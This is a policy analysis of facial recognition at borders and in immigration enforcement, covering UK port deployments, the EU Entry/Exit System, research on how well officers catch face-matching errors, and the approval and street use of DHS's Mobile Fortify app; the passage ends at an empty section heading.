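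The department should be able to tell whether the system is reliable. Its policy is to put staff volunteers on a test watchlist, have them walk past the camera at the start of a deployment, and count how often the system recognises them. But the published tables omit that recognition rate, so nobody outside the department can tell whether February's lack of alerts meant that no one on the watchlist passed the camera or that the system failed to recognise someone who did.

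### The threshold and the ceiling on false alerts

The department took its threshold from tests by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute. In the summer of 2022, NPL sent volunteers past police cameras during four deployments in London and one in Cardiff. At a threshold of 0.60, the system recognised 89% of those on the watchlist. About one passer-by in 6,000 caused a false alert when the watchlist held 10,000 photographs, and about one in 60,000 when it held 1,000. There were no false alerts at 0.64 or higher.

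According to the operating procedures, 0.64 is the level at which NPL detected no bias. That is accurate, but the test produced no false alerts, so it could not show how they would be distributed between groups once more people had passed the cameras. Medi pointed out that 80% of the people wrongly identified by live police facial recognition in London in 2025 were black. That percentage may come from a small number of cases, but a test with no false alerts cannot rule out such a pattern.

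The rules are also slightly inconsistent. The procedures require the authorising officer to confirm a threshold "above 0.64", but the companion policy sets it at 0.64, and the published tables list 0.64 for every session. The difference is unlikely to have changed any result, but the officer either confirmed something that wasn't quite true or didn't use the required wording.

The department also limits false alerts to one for every 1,000 people who pass the camera, a standard that the senior responsible officer endorsed. Whether that is strict depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. Suppose that 10,000 passengers pass and one of them is on the watchlist. Suppose too that the system recognises people on the list 90% of the time, as in the department's own illustration, and that false alerts are at the ceiling. On average there would be:

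- 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 correct alerts
- 10,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10 false alerts

About 8% of alerts (0.9 ÷ 10.9) would be correct, so officers who approached everyone the system flagged would stop about eleven innocent people for each person they wanted. The reviewers who look at the photographs first should reduce that number if they compare faces accurately.

The ceiling of one false alert in 1,000 is far higher than the equipment seems to need. At NPL's rate of one in 6,000, the same crowd would produce fewer than two false alerts, and about one alert in three would be correct. The Holyhead trials would have produced about ten false alerts at the ceiling rate, but they produced none. With so few faces scanned, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 3,400, but it is very unlikely to be one in 1,000. The Home Office could lower the ceiling considerably without much risk of breaching it.

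The ceiling is also hard to apply during a deployment. Most sessions at Holyhead involved fewer than 1,000 people, so a single false alert would have exceeded the ceiling, and a session with none proves very little. Silver would have to combine results from many ferries before deciding that the system was performing badly.

The Home Office policy attributes the number of false alerts mostly to the number of people scanned, and "to a lesser extent" to the size of the watchlist. NPL's figures suggest that watchlist size matters just as much. When the watchlist was ten times larger, false alerts were about ten times more common, as the standard calculation predicts. The Holyhead watchlist more than tripled between early November and February. An authorising officer who relied on the policy might not have realised that this would probably triple each passenger's risk of a false alert.

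### Should someone outside the department approve it?

The Home Office's consultation on new legislation, *Law enforcement use of biometrics facial recognition*, invited views on whether some uses should need higher authorisation or independent oversight. Gikay (2026), who teaches law at Brunel University of London, recommended a layered approach in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*. A statute would set the general rules, oversight mechanisms and main safeguards, and secondary legislation would set more detailed rules.

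Independent approval is one possible form of oversight, and British surveillance law already uses it. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a judicial commissioner must normally approve a minister's warrant to intercept someone's communications. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for the exceptional cases in which police may use real-time facial recognition in public places. A court or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use beforehand, except in urgent cases, when the police must apply within 24 hours.

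The main argument for independent authorisation is that proportionality requires someone to weigh the agency's interests against other people's. The authorising officer works for Immigration Enforcement, as do the director and probably everyone else who might object. They may all be conscientious, but ferry passengers have no representative in that process, and an official whose colleagues have spent weeks preparing an operation has reasons to find it necessary.

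The Home Office's case for internal approval is mostly implicit. Its policy describes the authority to deploy as "an operational one" and gives it to an "appropriately trained" Grade 7. The department presumably reasons that such an officer understands the intelligence, the port and the staff available, and can be held responsible for the result. A judge would see only the papers Immigration Enforcement had prepared. The procedures also involve a director to bring in regional and national considerations that the authorising officer might overlook.

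Operational knowledge is a good reason to let Silver stop a deployment, since a judge could not be expected to deal with problems such as glare on a camera. It is a weaker reason to keep the original approval inside the department. The procedures already give a director seven days to object, and an independent official could read the same documents in that time. The three trials between November and February would have needed only three decisions, so the workload would also be small.

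The workload would be much larger for the police. Ten forces own live facial recognition equipment and use it regularly, according to Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026). Parliament could therefore require independent authorisation only for certain kinds of deployment. Ports are a reasonable candidate, because passengers leaving a ferry can't easily take another route.

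An outside official might well have approved all three trials, but would probably have asked why the watchlist needed to grow from about 4,867 people to 6,535 after the first six days produced two alerts. The Home Office has not published an explanation.

### Pausing the Entry/Exit System

The EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) operates continuously, so nobody authorises each day's checks. Regulation 2025/1534, which allowed countries to introduce the system in stages, also let them suspend it temporarily at particular border crossings. National authorities made that decision without needing the European Commission's permission.

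Portugal made the most conspicuous use of the power. At the end of December 2025, after passengers at Lisbon airport had queued for hours, the government suspended the EES there for three months and sent more officers to the border. The suspension was not a response to wrong matches. The system had no entry records for visitors who arrived at Lisbon in those months, so officers had to rely on passport stamps to work out how long they had stayed.

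Once every country had the system at its borders in April 2026, governments could suspend only part of the procedure, such as taking fingerprints and photographs. They could do so for 90 days, with a possible 60-day extension to cover the summer. Airlines asked for a full suspension in 2026, but the EU refused. Granting the request would probably have required another regulation, since the existing one no longer allowed a full suspension even at a single airport.

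The remaining power to suspend the EES because of long queues expired in September 2026. Officers can still store records locally and upload them later if the central system fails. Neither arrangement was designed for a system that runs smoothly but matches people wrongly. No one at an EU border post has a power like Silver's to switch off face matching when its results no longer justify its use. A national data protection regulator can order a border authority to stop, but would first have to learn of the problem.

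## Can the officer at the gate correct the machine?

Border officers can overrule face-matching software, and they routinely do when it fails to recognise an honest passenger, because that passenger then goes to an officer with their passport. False matches are much harder to correct, because many gates open without anyone comparing the passenger with the passport photo. Even when people do compare faces, they miss a good share of impostors in experiments.

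### What the officer can do

After a TVS match at a US airport, the CBP officer who decides on admission can still ask questions or look at the passport if something seems wrong.

Under the Department of Homeland Security's 2025 rule, the officer checks the passport by hand if TVS finds no match. Every inspection booth also has a fingerprint reader. Fingerprints are probably the officer's best tool because they don't depend on the face, but they can't help with a first-time visitor whose prints the government has never taken.

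When a match fails at departure, the gate agent checks the passenger's passport. CBP's outbound officers are also notified on their mobile devices and may come to the gate. If the officers find nothing against the passenger, they allow boarding. Otherwise they may take the passenger away for questioning. DHS admits that mismatches have caused some improper delays. When a US citizen opts out, the gate agent has to compare the face with the passport by eye.

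At an EES kiosk, visitors scan their own passports and the machine photographs them, while a border guard supervises. If the new photograph doesn't match the visitor's file, the guard can check fingerprints or search the database for another file. Visitors have no equivalent of the American opt-out, and anyone who refuses to give the biometrics the law requires can't enter.

A British e-gate leaves the officer with the least to do. It opens on a match and sends anyone it can't match to a staffed desk, where a Border Force officer starts the passport check again. Passengers can also choose a desk from the start. One officer watches several gates at once. *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* (2018) notes that the people who supervise such systems can intervene and override them, but their ability to do so depends on how much time they have. If an officer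 watches five gates and each lets a passenger through every 15 seconds, the officer has three seconds per passenger, less any time spent helping people use the gates.

### The rule that two people must agree

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, an authority may not act on a remote identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. To keep the burden small, the Act's preamble allows the person operating the system to be one of the two, and it may be enough for the system to log both confirmations automatically.

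The same article exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person requirement where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A border agency therefore can't exempt itself without such a law. The legislators who write that law will probably hear mostly from the ministry that would pay for the second officer.

The two-person rule is among the postponed high-risk rules, and it would make little difference at most gates anyway because it doesn't cover one-to-one checks. The Act doesn't bind British immigration officials, but they already have two officers review each alert at ports.

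### What is left once the passport goes

Border agencies are moving towards what Burt calls "frictionless travel". At some US departure gates, a face match already replaces the boarding pass, and CBP plans to install cameras that would let arriving passengers walk through without stopping.

Officers still question people about their plans, judge whether they meet the conditions of entry, and deal with passengers whom the cameras fail to recognise. But they no longer compare the face with the document themselves before the software gives an answer. Calling out a passenger's name, as an officer did in the San Francisco trial, is a friendly way to confirm a match but a weak test of it, because an impostor will answer to the name on the document.

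Travellers still have to carry their passports, so an officer who doubts a match can ask to see the passport. But the officer needs a reason to doubt the match, and may have only a few seconds to look at a face the software has already accepted.

### How well people compare faces

The best-known test of officials who match faces for a living took place at the Sydney Passport Office, whose staff decide passport applications. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) had 34 students approach 30 officers one at a time with numbered cards. The officer typed in the number, and a laptop showed a photograph of either that student or someone who looked similar. The officer had ten seconds to look at it. The students didn't know which photograph their card would bring up, so they couldn't give the answer away by looking nervous.

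The officers accepted 14% of the false photographs and rejected 6% of the genuine ones. The test was easier than border work in some ways. The photographs were only a few days old, and the researchers had to choose each lookalike from 17 students of the same sex, whereas a real impostor can look for a better likeness. But the officers could not ask questions or examine a document, as they could at a border. The 14% therefore measures only how well they compare faces, and a full inspection should catch more impostors.

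The longest-serving officers were no more accurate than the recent recruits. On average, the officers had been in the job for eight years and seven months, and nearly all had taken a short course that taught them to compare faces feature by feature. On a standard face-matching test, they averaged 79.2%, against 81.3% for the general population, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Officers normally never hear about an impostor they accepted, and White and colleagues suggest that officers don't improve because they rarely find out whether they were right.

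When 27 officers and 38 students compared new pictures with official ID or with photographs taken two years earlier, they correctly judged only 70.9% of the pairs that showed the same person, compared with 89.4% of the pairs that showed different people. A passport can be ten years old, so ageing may cause officers to doubt many honest travellers.

Border guards might match faces better than people who process applications, but there is little sign of such an advantage in other security work. Weatherford and colleagues (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, found that security professionals matched faces to identity documents no better than other people did. They suspected that the professionals did not realise how often they were wrong and may have relied on digital aids.

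In the Sydney test, half the cards were false. At a border, hardly any travellers carry someone else's passport, which may make impostors easier to miss. Papesh and Goldinger (2014), in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, asked volunteers to compare recent photographs with student ID photographs, some of them seven years old. Each volunteer judged more than 200 pairs. When half the pairs showed different people, volunteers missed about 20% of the mismatches, according to Medical Xpress (2014). They missed a larger share when only 10% of the pairs were mismatches.

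In four experiments, Papesh and Goldinger tried several ways to remove this effect. They let volunteers correct their answers, asked how certain they were, and gave them a second look at the faces, but the effect persisted each time. In another set of experiments, however, people caught mismatches as often when 2% of the pairs were mismatched as when half were. The mismatch rate at a passport desk is probably far below 2%, so neither result settles what happens there.

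### When the software answers first

A border officer often knows the software's answer before looking at the passenger. To measure the effect of knowing it, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a booklet of 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some booklets gave no advice, while the rest labelled each pair "same person" or "different people". The researchers attributed these labels to a computer or to another human. Every pair had each label in half of the labelled booklets, so half the labels were right.

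| Label on the pair | Same-person pairs accepted | Different-person pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

The labels might have made people look less carefully, or they might have changed how much resemblance people required to accept a pair. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, can distinguish these effects. *H* is the share of same-person pairs people accept, and *F* is the share of different-person pairs they accept. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve.

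- Sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- Criterion: *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Sensitivity measures how well people distinguish pairs showing the same person from pairs showing different people. It was 1.24 with the "same person" label and 1.38 with the other, a difference within the margin of error. The criterion measures how much resemblance people require before they answer "same". It was 0.05 with the "same person" label and 0.27 with the other. The volunteers could tell the faces apart about equally well in both cases, but they required less resemblance to answer "same" when they saw the "same person" label.

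An officer who has just seen the software report a match will require less resemblance to accept that two faces belong to the same person. This makes false matches harder to catch, since some of the people the software has matched will be impostors. Telling the volunteers that the answer came from a person had the same effect as telling them it came from a computer, even though more of them said they distrusted other people's judgement than a computer's.

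Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, found that people had more trouble overruling a wrong answer from an imaginary system than deciding without its help. Participants followed the system's labels even when the researchers told them not to. But the system was right only 60% of the time, and the one in Howard and colleagues' study only 50%. No border agency would buy either, so the results may not apply to officers who work with good software.

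Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, dealt with this objection by basing their simulated system on a real algorithm. That algorithm judged all 168 pairs in their test correctly, so they introduced a few errors by reversing its answers on the pairs closest to its threshold. In their first experiment, 53 volunteers judged half the pairs alone and half with the system's advice. The researchers told them truthfully that the system would be right 97.6% of the time.

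With the system's advice, the volunteers' accuracy rose from 75.5% to 83.5%. They still made about 14 mistakes in 84 pairs, whereas they would have made two if they had copied every answer. They overruled many correct answers and accepted some of the wrong ones. In another experiment, the system made errors only on easy pairs, which more than 89% of people had judged correctly without help. Volunteers often failed to correct even these errors. This is the most worrying result in the study, because a human check ought to work best on mistakes that people can easily see.

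People rely on the software more when they are hurried. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants decided whether each pair matched, saw the software's answer and then gave a final answer. The software's advice helped most when they had only two seconds. But when the software was wrong, seeing its answer reduced their accuracy by 44% of its starting level at two seconds and by 31% at ten. The software got only two pairs wrong at each speed, so the difference could be chance.

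| Experiment | People alone | People with advice | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock, yes-or-no advice | 75.5% | 83.5% | 97.6% |
| Carragher and Hancock, similarity scores added | 76.2% | 86.6% | 97.6% |
| Hua and colleagues | 65.3% | 78.9% | 92.3% |

People made better decisions with the software's help every time, but those decisions were still worse than the software's own. The participants were members of the public. Trained officers might do better, though the Sydney results give little reason to expect it. The researchers also chose the software's error rate, so the table can't show how large the gap would be at a real gate.

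Officers' beliefs about the software may also affect whether they correct it. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, gave 94 participants advice from a system that was right about 93% of the time, but described its accuracy as 95%, 70% or unknown. Participants relied on it more when they thought it was more accurate. If an agency tells its officers that its software is accurate, they will probably trust it more, including when it is wrong.

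Checking the results of a search through a large gallery is harder, and a border guard may face a similar task after searching the whole EES database for a traveller. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave passport officers lists of the eight faces that software ranked as most similar to an applicant. The officers made mistakes on about half the lists, as did untrained students, although the officers checked around 60 lists a day in their normal work.

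Showing a confidence score for each candidate may bias the officer's judgment. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people to compare a suspect with three candidates, whose scores were assigned at random. Participants thought the candidate with the high score looked most like the suspect.

People make poor checkers for at least two reasons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) argues that software tends to fail on difficult faces, which people may also be unable to judge. People also add their own mistakes, as Rob Jenkins, one of the psychologists who ran the Sydney study, told Canadian parliamentarians in April 2022 (openparliament.ca, 2022). He still wanted a human safeguard, because people can catch egregious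 errors before anyone acts on them.

### A million travellers

Suppose that a million travellers use an airport's automated gates and that 100 of them are impostors carrying someone else's passport. The gates wrongly admit one impostor and refer the other 99 to an officer, along with 3% of the genuine travellers. These rates are assumed, but the 3% is in line with CBP's target of matching at least 97%.

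- Genuine travellers referred: 999,900 × 0.03 = 29,997
- Impostors referred: 99
- Referrals for each impostor: (29,997 + 99) ÷ 99 = 304

About one referral in 300 is therefore an impostor. If officers make mistakes at the Sydney rates, they admit 14% of the 99 impostors, or about 14 people. They also wrongly doubt 6% of the genuine travellers, or about 1,800 people, who will presumably face more questions.

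| Arrangement | Impostors admitted | Genuine travellers doubted |
|---|---|---|
| The gate's decision is final | 1 | 29,997 |
| Officers check everyone, without gates | 14 | 59,994 |
| Officers check only the people the gates refer | 15 | 1,800 |

Gates and officers together admit slightly more impostors than officers would alone, because an impostor has to fool only one of them. The officers clear about 28,200 honest travellers whom the gates had wrongly refused, but they also admit 14 impostors whom the gates had caught.

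The assumption that gates miss 1% of impostors is ten times CBP's ceiling for false acceptances, which is 0.1%. Carragher and Hancock report the same 0.1% for European automated gates. But a careful impostor will choose the passport of someone who looks similar, so an average rate may not apply. Using 0.1% would hardly change the result, since officers would still admit about 14 impostors.

The officers' error rate matters much more. When the software in Fysh and Bindemann's study gave no answer, participants spotted 40% to 69% of mismatches. Officers who did that badly would admit between 31 and 59 of the 99 impostors. But officers who took fingerprints or asked good questions might admit very few.

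The officer also knows that the gate has refused the passenger, and Howard and colleagues' results suggest that this should make the officer more suspicious. But after 300 honest passengers in a row, most people would expect the next one to be honest too. Howard and colleagues warned that staff might get used to explaining away the software's refusals. An agency could reduce the problem by improving its cameras so that the gates refer fewer genuine travellers. If the gates referred only 1% of them, about one referral in 100 would be an impostor.

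### Does a human check make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them. He also thinks the policies do harm, because a government can defend a flawed system by promising that a person will catch its mistakes. When that person fails, they can take the blame for a decision that senior officials made. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works and submit that evidence to public review before they use the system.

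DHS comes close to what Green describes. In its 2025 rule, it asserts that people can compare faces better with a machine's help, "and vice versa". The experiments strongly support the claim that machines help people. For the claim that people help machines, DHS cites *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018), in which forensic face examiners, other specialists, students and algorithms took a difficult test. The examiners did better than the students, and combining one examiner's judgement with an algorithm's produced perfect accuracy.

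But the examiners and the algorithm in that study judged the faces separately, and the researchers combined their answers statistically. Forensic examiners can also spend months on a comparison, while an officer at a TVS booth has seconds and starts from the record the software has selected. The study is good evidence that people and software make different mistakes, but it doesn't show that an officer will correct the software's mistakes.

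Green's argument is weaker when the software fails to recognise someone. In the example above, about 30,000 honest travellers would be stuck without an officer to help them. Officers also do much more than compare faces. Green's objection applies mainly to false matches, and a government shouldn't present the officer as a safeguard against those if the gate opens before the officer has looked.

White and colleagues found no benefit from the usual training course, which weakens the most obvious reply to Green, that officers could be better trained. Telling people during training whether each answer was right looks more promising, though the gains have been modest. Agencies need testers anyway to measure false matches, and could use them to give officers this feedback.

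The case for choosing officers who are good at the task is stronger. Some of the Sydney officers made no mistakes on a test, while others scored below 70%, when guessing would have given 50%. People tend to score about the same when they repeat a test, so an agency could identify the best performers cheaply. If the officers in the example missed 5% of impostors instead of 14%, they would admit five. Bobak, Dowsett and Bate (2016), in *Solving the Border Control Problem*, proposed looking for "super-recognisers", people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces.

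Super-recognisers may not suit every job. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023), which included a test of 27 forensic departments in 14 countries, found them as accurate as trained examiners but more inclined to answer "same person", and extremely confident when they were wrong. Both traits are drawbacks when the job is to catch impostors. Bobak and colleagues had found the opposite tendency on difficult pairs. *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* (2026) notes that researchers still don't agree on how to identify super-recognisers and don't know exactly how much better they are.

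It is also unclear whether good face matchers make better use of software. Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, found that people who did best with a system's help also tended to do well without it. In Carragher and Hancock's earlier study, however, skilled people gained no more from the software's advice than others did. Selecting officers for face-matching skill should therefore improve their own judgement, but it may not change how they respond to the machine.

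Agencies could also change what officers see and when they see it. A similarity score might help an officer tell a strong match from a borderline one. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller and colleagues, 2024) found that a yes-or-no answer biased people more than a score did, but overall accuracy was about the same. Delaying the score didn't help either. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 77 participants could ask for the score after seeing the software's answer. They asked in only 12.6% of cases, and when the software was right, they did worse after asking.

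In another experiment in the same study, 86 participants first judged each pair on their own and saw the software's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They could then change their minds. Their final accuracy was 93.17%, slightly above the software's 92.5%. This is one of the few cases in which people who saw a machine's answers did better than the machine.

However, this arrangement was worse at catching the software's mistakes. The software was wrong on 7.5% of pairs. When participants saw its advice from the start, they agreed with its wrong answer on 2.12% of all pairs, or about 28% of its errors. Under this arrangement, they did so on 2.82% of all pairs, or about 38% of its errors (2.82 ÷ 7.5). In most of these cases, they had already made the same mistake on their own, so no disagreement prompted them to look again. The extra accuracy came from making better use of the software's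 correct answers.

Hua and colleagues also asked participants for a judgement before showing them the software's advice, but the participants still performed far worse than the software. This may be partly because the faces had disappeared by the time the advice appeared, so participants couldn't look again. An officer with the passenger still at the desk could.

The AI Act's two-person rule also depends on officers judging independently. If two officers each wrongly accepted 14% of false matches and their errors were unrelated, both would accept only about 2% (0.14 × 0.14). In practice they would look at the same photographs and find the same lookalikes confusing. Howard and colleagues' results suggest that knowing the first officer's answer would also influence the second as much as knowing a computer's. The requirement to confirm a match "separately" is therefore the most valuable part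 of the rule, but a log of two confirmations doesn't prove that the second officer decided without knowing the first one's answer.

Unaided people take about five or six seconds to compare two faces. At five seconds each, checking a million travellers would take officers nearly 1,400 hours, so an agency would probably ask for independent judgements only at the desk. But officers there already know that the gate refused every passenger it sent them. To hide the refusals, the agency could also send the desk a random selection of passengers the gates had matched, without telling officers which were which. That would delay some honest people, but it would give officers a chance to catch false matches.

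Software could then combine the officer's judgement with its own match score, as Phillips and colleagues did with their examiners' judgements. This may be the most accurate way to use both, but the officer would no longer make the final decision.

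## Who approves a new use of photographs taken at the border?

Once a government has a large collection of travellers' photographs and software to search it, officials find other uses for both. Whether the original approval covers those uses depends on the wording of the law. In the United States, CBP adapted its airport matching service into a phone app for agents on city streets, and privacy officers at two agencies decided that existing paperwork was enough. In the European Union, police can search the Entry/Exit System (EES) only for particular cases, normally after a separate office has checked the request. In Britain, the Home Office writes its own guidance, which usually requires border officers to get a manager's approval before searching passport photographs.

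### How an airport system became a phone app

CBP built the app Mobile Fortify and provides it to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country. An agent points a phone at someone's face, and the app sends the photograph to the Traveler Verification Service (TVS). If TVS finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingertips and search DHS's main fingerprint database. A match can bring up the person's name, date of birth, family relationships and possible citizenship status, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*.

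At a departure gate, TVS typically searches photographs of a few hundred expected passengers. ICE's facial recognition app is linked to records from the State Department, CBP, the FBI and the states, according to user manuals described in 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) gives a much higher total for the government databases behind the app.

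Even a gallery of 200 million photographs is nearly 700,000 times the size of the gallery for a flight of 300. At a false match rate of 1 in a million per comparison, a stranger would match 200 of the photographs on average. CBP must therefore use a far stricter threshold or show agents only the closest match. Either way, officials can't judge from good results at a boarding gate how well the app works on a pavement, where people may be looking away from the phone.

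### Who approved it in May 2025

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered a crackdown on illegal immigration, and DHS later cited that order as a reason for the app. Before the app was approved, DHS loosened several of its controls. In February it removed Directive 026-11, its rule on facial recognition, from its website, which left the directive's status unclear. Later that month it marked its 2016 privacy policy for mobile apps as "archived", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes privacy policy for mobile applications from website*. That policy had allowed DHS apps to collect personal information only when a DHS mission directly required it, and officials had to document why.

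A headquarters official working directly for the chief privacy officer used to sign the department's privacy reviews. Roman Jankowski, the current chief privacy officer, gave that authority to the agencies in one of his first acts in the post, WIRED reported in March 2026. CBP and ICE could then approve privacy paperwork for an app that CBP had built and ICE wanted.

They did so in a privacy threshold analysis. The two agencies' privacy officers found that Mobile Fortify was privacy sensitive and required an impact assessment, but decided that existing documents were sufficient, including a 2019 assessment of an ICE enforcement database. In a letter to Jankowski, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (2025) and other groups objected that this assessment covered people ICE was investigating or could deport, whereas agents can use the app on anyone they meet. The objection is strong, because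 officials writing about known suspects in 2019 had no reason to consider the risks of photographing strangers, including citizens.

The letter dates the threshold analysis to 12 May 2025. Immigration Policy Tracking Project and Biometric Update date it to February, which could put it before DHS removed the directive. May seems more likely, because WIRED's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are*, based on DHS records, also places the approval in that month. WIRED concluded that the app was approved only after DHS had abandoned its own privacy rules. The order of events is consistent with that conclusion, but it doesn't prove that officials would have refused the app under the old rules, since the chief information officer, whose approval the directive required, might have approved it.

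The privacy officers decided whether DHS had enough paperwork, not whether the app was accurate enough for street use or whether agents should use it there. According to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Mobile Fortify Fact Sheet*, ICE put the app into the field during beta testing, when developers are still looking for faults.

CBP and ICE both later listed the app in DHS's public AI inventory as "high-impact" and already deployed. CBP considered its monitoring sufficient. ICE was still working on monitoring and had not yet identified the app's likely effects in an AI impact assessment, according to a WIRED report quoted in Techdirt's *ICE, CBP Knew Facial Recognition App Couldn’t Do What DHS Says It*. White House rules require that assessment before deployment, but the April 2026 deadline for complying had not yet passed.

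The public knows about the May decision because 404 Media obtained the threshold analysis through a freedom of information request. DHS has since ordered staff to label such analyses as drafts exempt from disclosure, and has reportedly removed several CBP privacy officials who questioned whether that was legal, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS directs privacy compliance assessments be labeled drafts exempt from disclosure*. If the order stands, it will be harder for the public to learn who approved future apps.

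### On the street

Illinois and Chicago allege in a lawsuit that agents had used Mobile Fortify more than 100,000 times by January 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*. If the app launched around June 2025, as the complaint alleges, agents averaged roughly 450 scans a day.

People, including US citizens, can't refuse a scan by ICE's app, and DHS keeps their photographs for 15 years even if they match nobody, according to 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*. At airports, citizens may decline to be photographed, and if they agree, CBP's policy is to delete the picture within 12 hours. CBP's airport promises therefore don't protect citizens when an agent uses the same matching service elsewhere.

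In the best-documented mistake, ICE's facial recognition app returned two different names for a woman detained in Oregon, both wrong, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. An agent testified that she was handcuffed and looking down, so he moved her to take the first picture, and she yelped in pain. The app suggested a woman named Maria. Agents called out "Maria, Maria", and when she didn't react, they took another photograph and the app returned a different name.

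The agent described the first result as "a maybe" and the second as "possible". According to WIRED, he said the app did not show a confidence level for a match, so he had to compare the facial features himself. Experiments on face matching suggest that he would have found this difficult and that the app's result would have influenced him.

One case isn't enough to calculate an error rate, and this one came to light because a court questioned the agent. Another case that critics cite is weaker evidence because it probably involved a different system. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's letter mentions a US citizen in Florida whom officials said they could deport after a "biometric confirmation of his identity", but reporters covered that case in April 2025, before the app's approval.

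### Is a match a lead or a final answer?

Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had described a match in the facial recognition app as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. According to his account in 404 Media's *ICE and CBP Agents Are Scanning Peoples’ Faces on the Street*, an officer could ignore a birth certificate showing American citizenship if the app identified the person as a foreigner. Thompson opposes the app and was reporting a conversation, so ICE's written instructions may be more cautious.

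If his account is accurate, ICE reversed the usual rule. Nathan Wessler of the ACLU told WIRED that every manufacturer and every police department with a policy treats a match only as a lead. Directive 026-11 took a similar position, and CBP officers at airports can check the passport if they doubt a match. A birth certificate is weaker proof of identity than a passport because it has no photograph, and an agent may reasonably suspect that someone has borrowed it. That suspicion would justify further checks, but not treating the result of a search of hundreds of millions of faces as conclusive.

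In the Oregon case, the agent did not treat the match as conclusive. When asked what gave him probable cause, he cited the possible match, the woman's use of Spanish, and her presence among people who appeared to be foreigners. The last two also apply to many citizens. An agency can therefore follow the rule against relying solely on a match and still detain people on very little evidence.

DHS has said little in defence of the app. In October 2025 it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods". The following June it told NPR that its methods were constitutional and that ICE used technology "while respecting civil liberties and privacy interests". A better practical argument is that agents often meet people who carry no documents, and a correct match could quickly clear a citizen or lawful resident whom they would otherwise detain. Testing that argument would require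 DHS to publish how many scans led to releases, how many led to arrests, and how many matches were wrong.

### Does approval for border checks cover street scans?

DHS bases its legal case on general immigration statutes, which let officers identify people and enforce immigration law. Its 2025 rule on face scans also allows the department to use travellers' photographs for "other lawful purposes". DHS could argue that identifying someone who has overstayed a visa is such a purpose. That argument reasonably supports searching a foreign visitor's photograph, but it explains less well why agents may photograph a citizen in Chicago and keep the picture for 15 years.

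The Privacy Act of 1974 is the main law on new uses of federal records. Before an agency uses a system of records in a new way, it must publish a notice and give the public at least 30 days to comment, but nobody outside the agency has to approve the new use. The Act also bars agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their right to free speech, except for authorised law enforcement.

DHS stores the app's photographs in its Automated Targeting System, which CBP uses to assess the risk posed by travellers and cargo. The system's current notice, from 2012, covers people such as passengers, aircraft crew and importers, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Complaint* (2026), filed in July for the group and three US citizens who had observed immigration agents. A pedestrian who has not travelled does not fit easily into any of those categories. But the notice also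 lets DHS use the data to help enforce any law it administers, and the department could argue that this covers street scans. The group's argument about who may be in the system seems stronger than its argument about how DHS may use data on travellers already in it.

Courts have not yet decided whether the May 2025 approval was adequate. Illinois and Chicago challenged the app as part of a wider case against Operation Midway Blitz, the 2025 immigration crackdown in the Chicago area. On 30 November 2026 Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the case because the state and city had not shown they had the right to sue. They had filed in January, after many agents had left, so future harm was only "speculation", according to The Chicago Focal's *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026).

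The ruling did not settle whether the app is lawful. Ellis gave the plaintiffs until 1 February 2027 to file again (Miller, 2026, *Isabel’s afternoon roundup*). She advised them to focus on policies that affect them directly and that officials are actively enforcing. A claim about Mobile Fortify might meet the enforcement condition if agents are still scanning people in Illinois. Showing a direct effect may be harder, because the people photographed are residents, not the state or the city.

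### Local police get the same power

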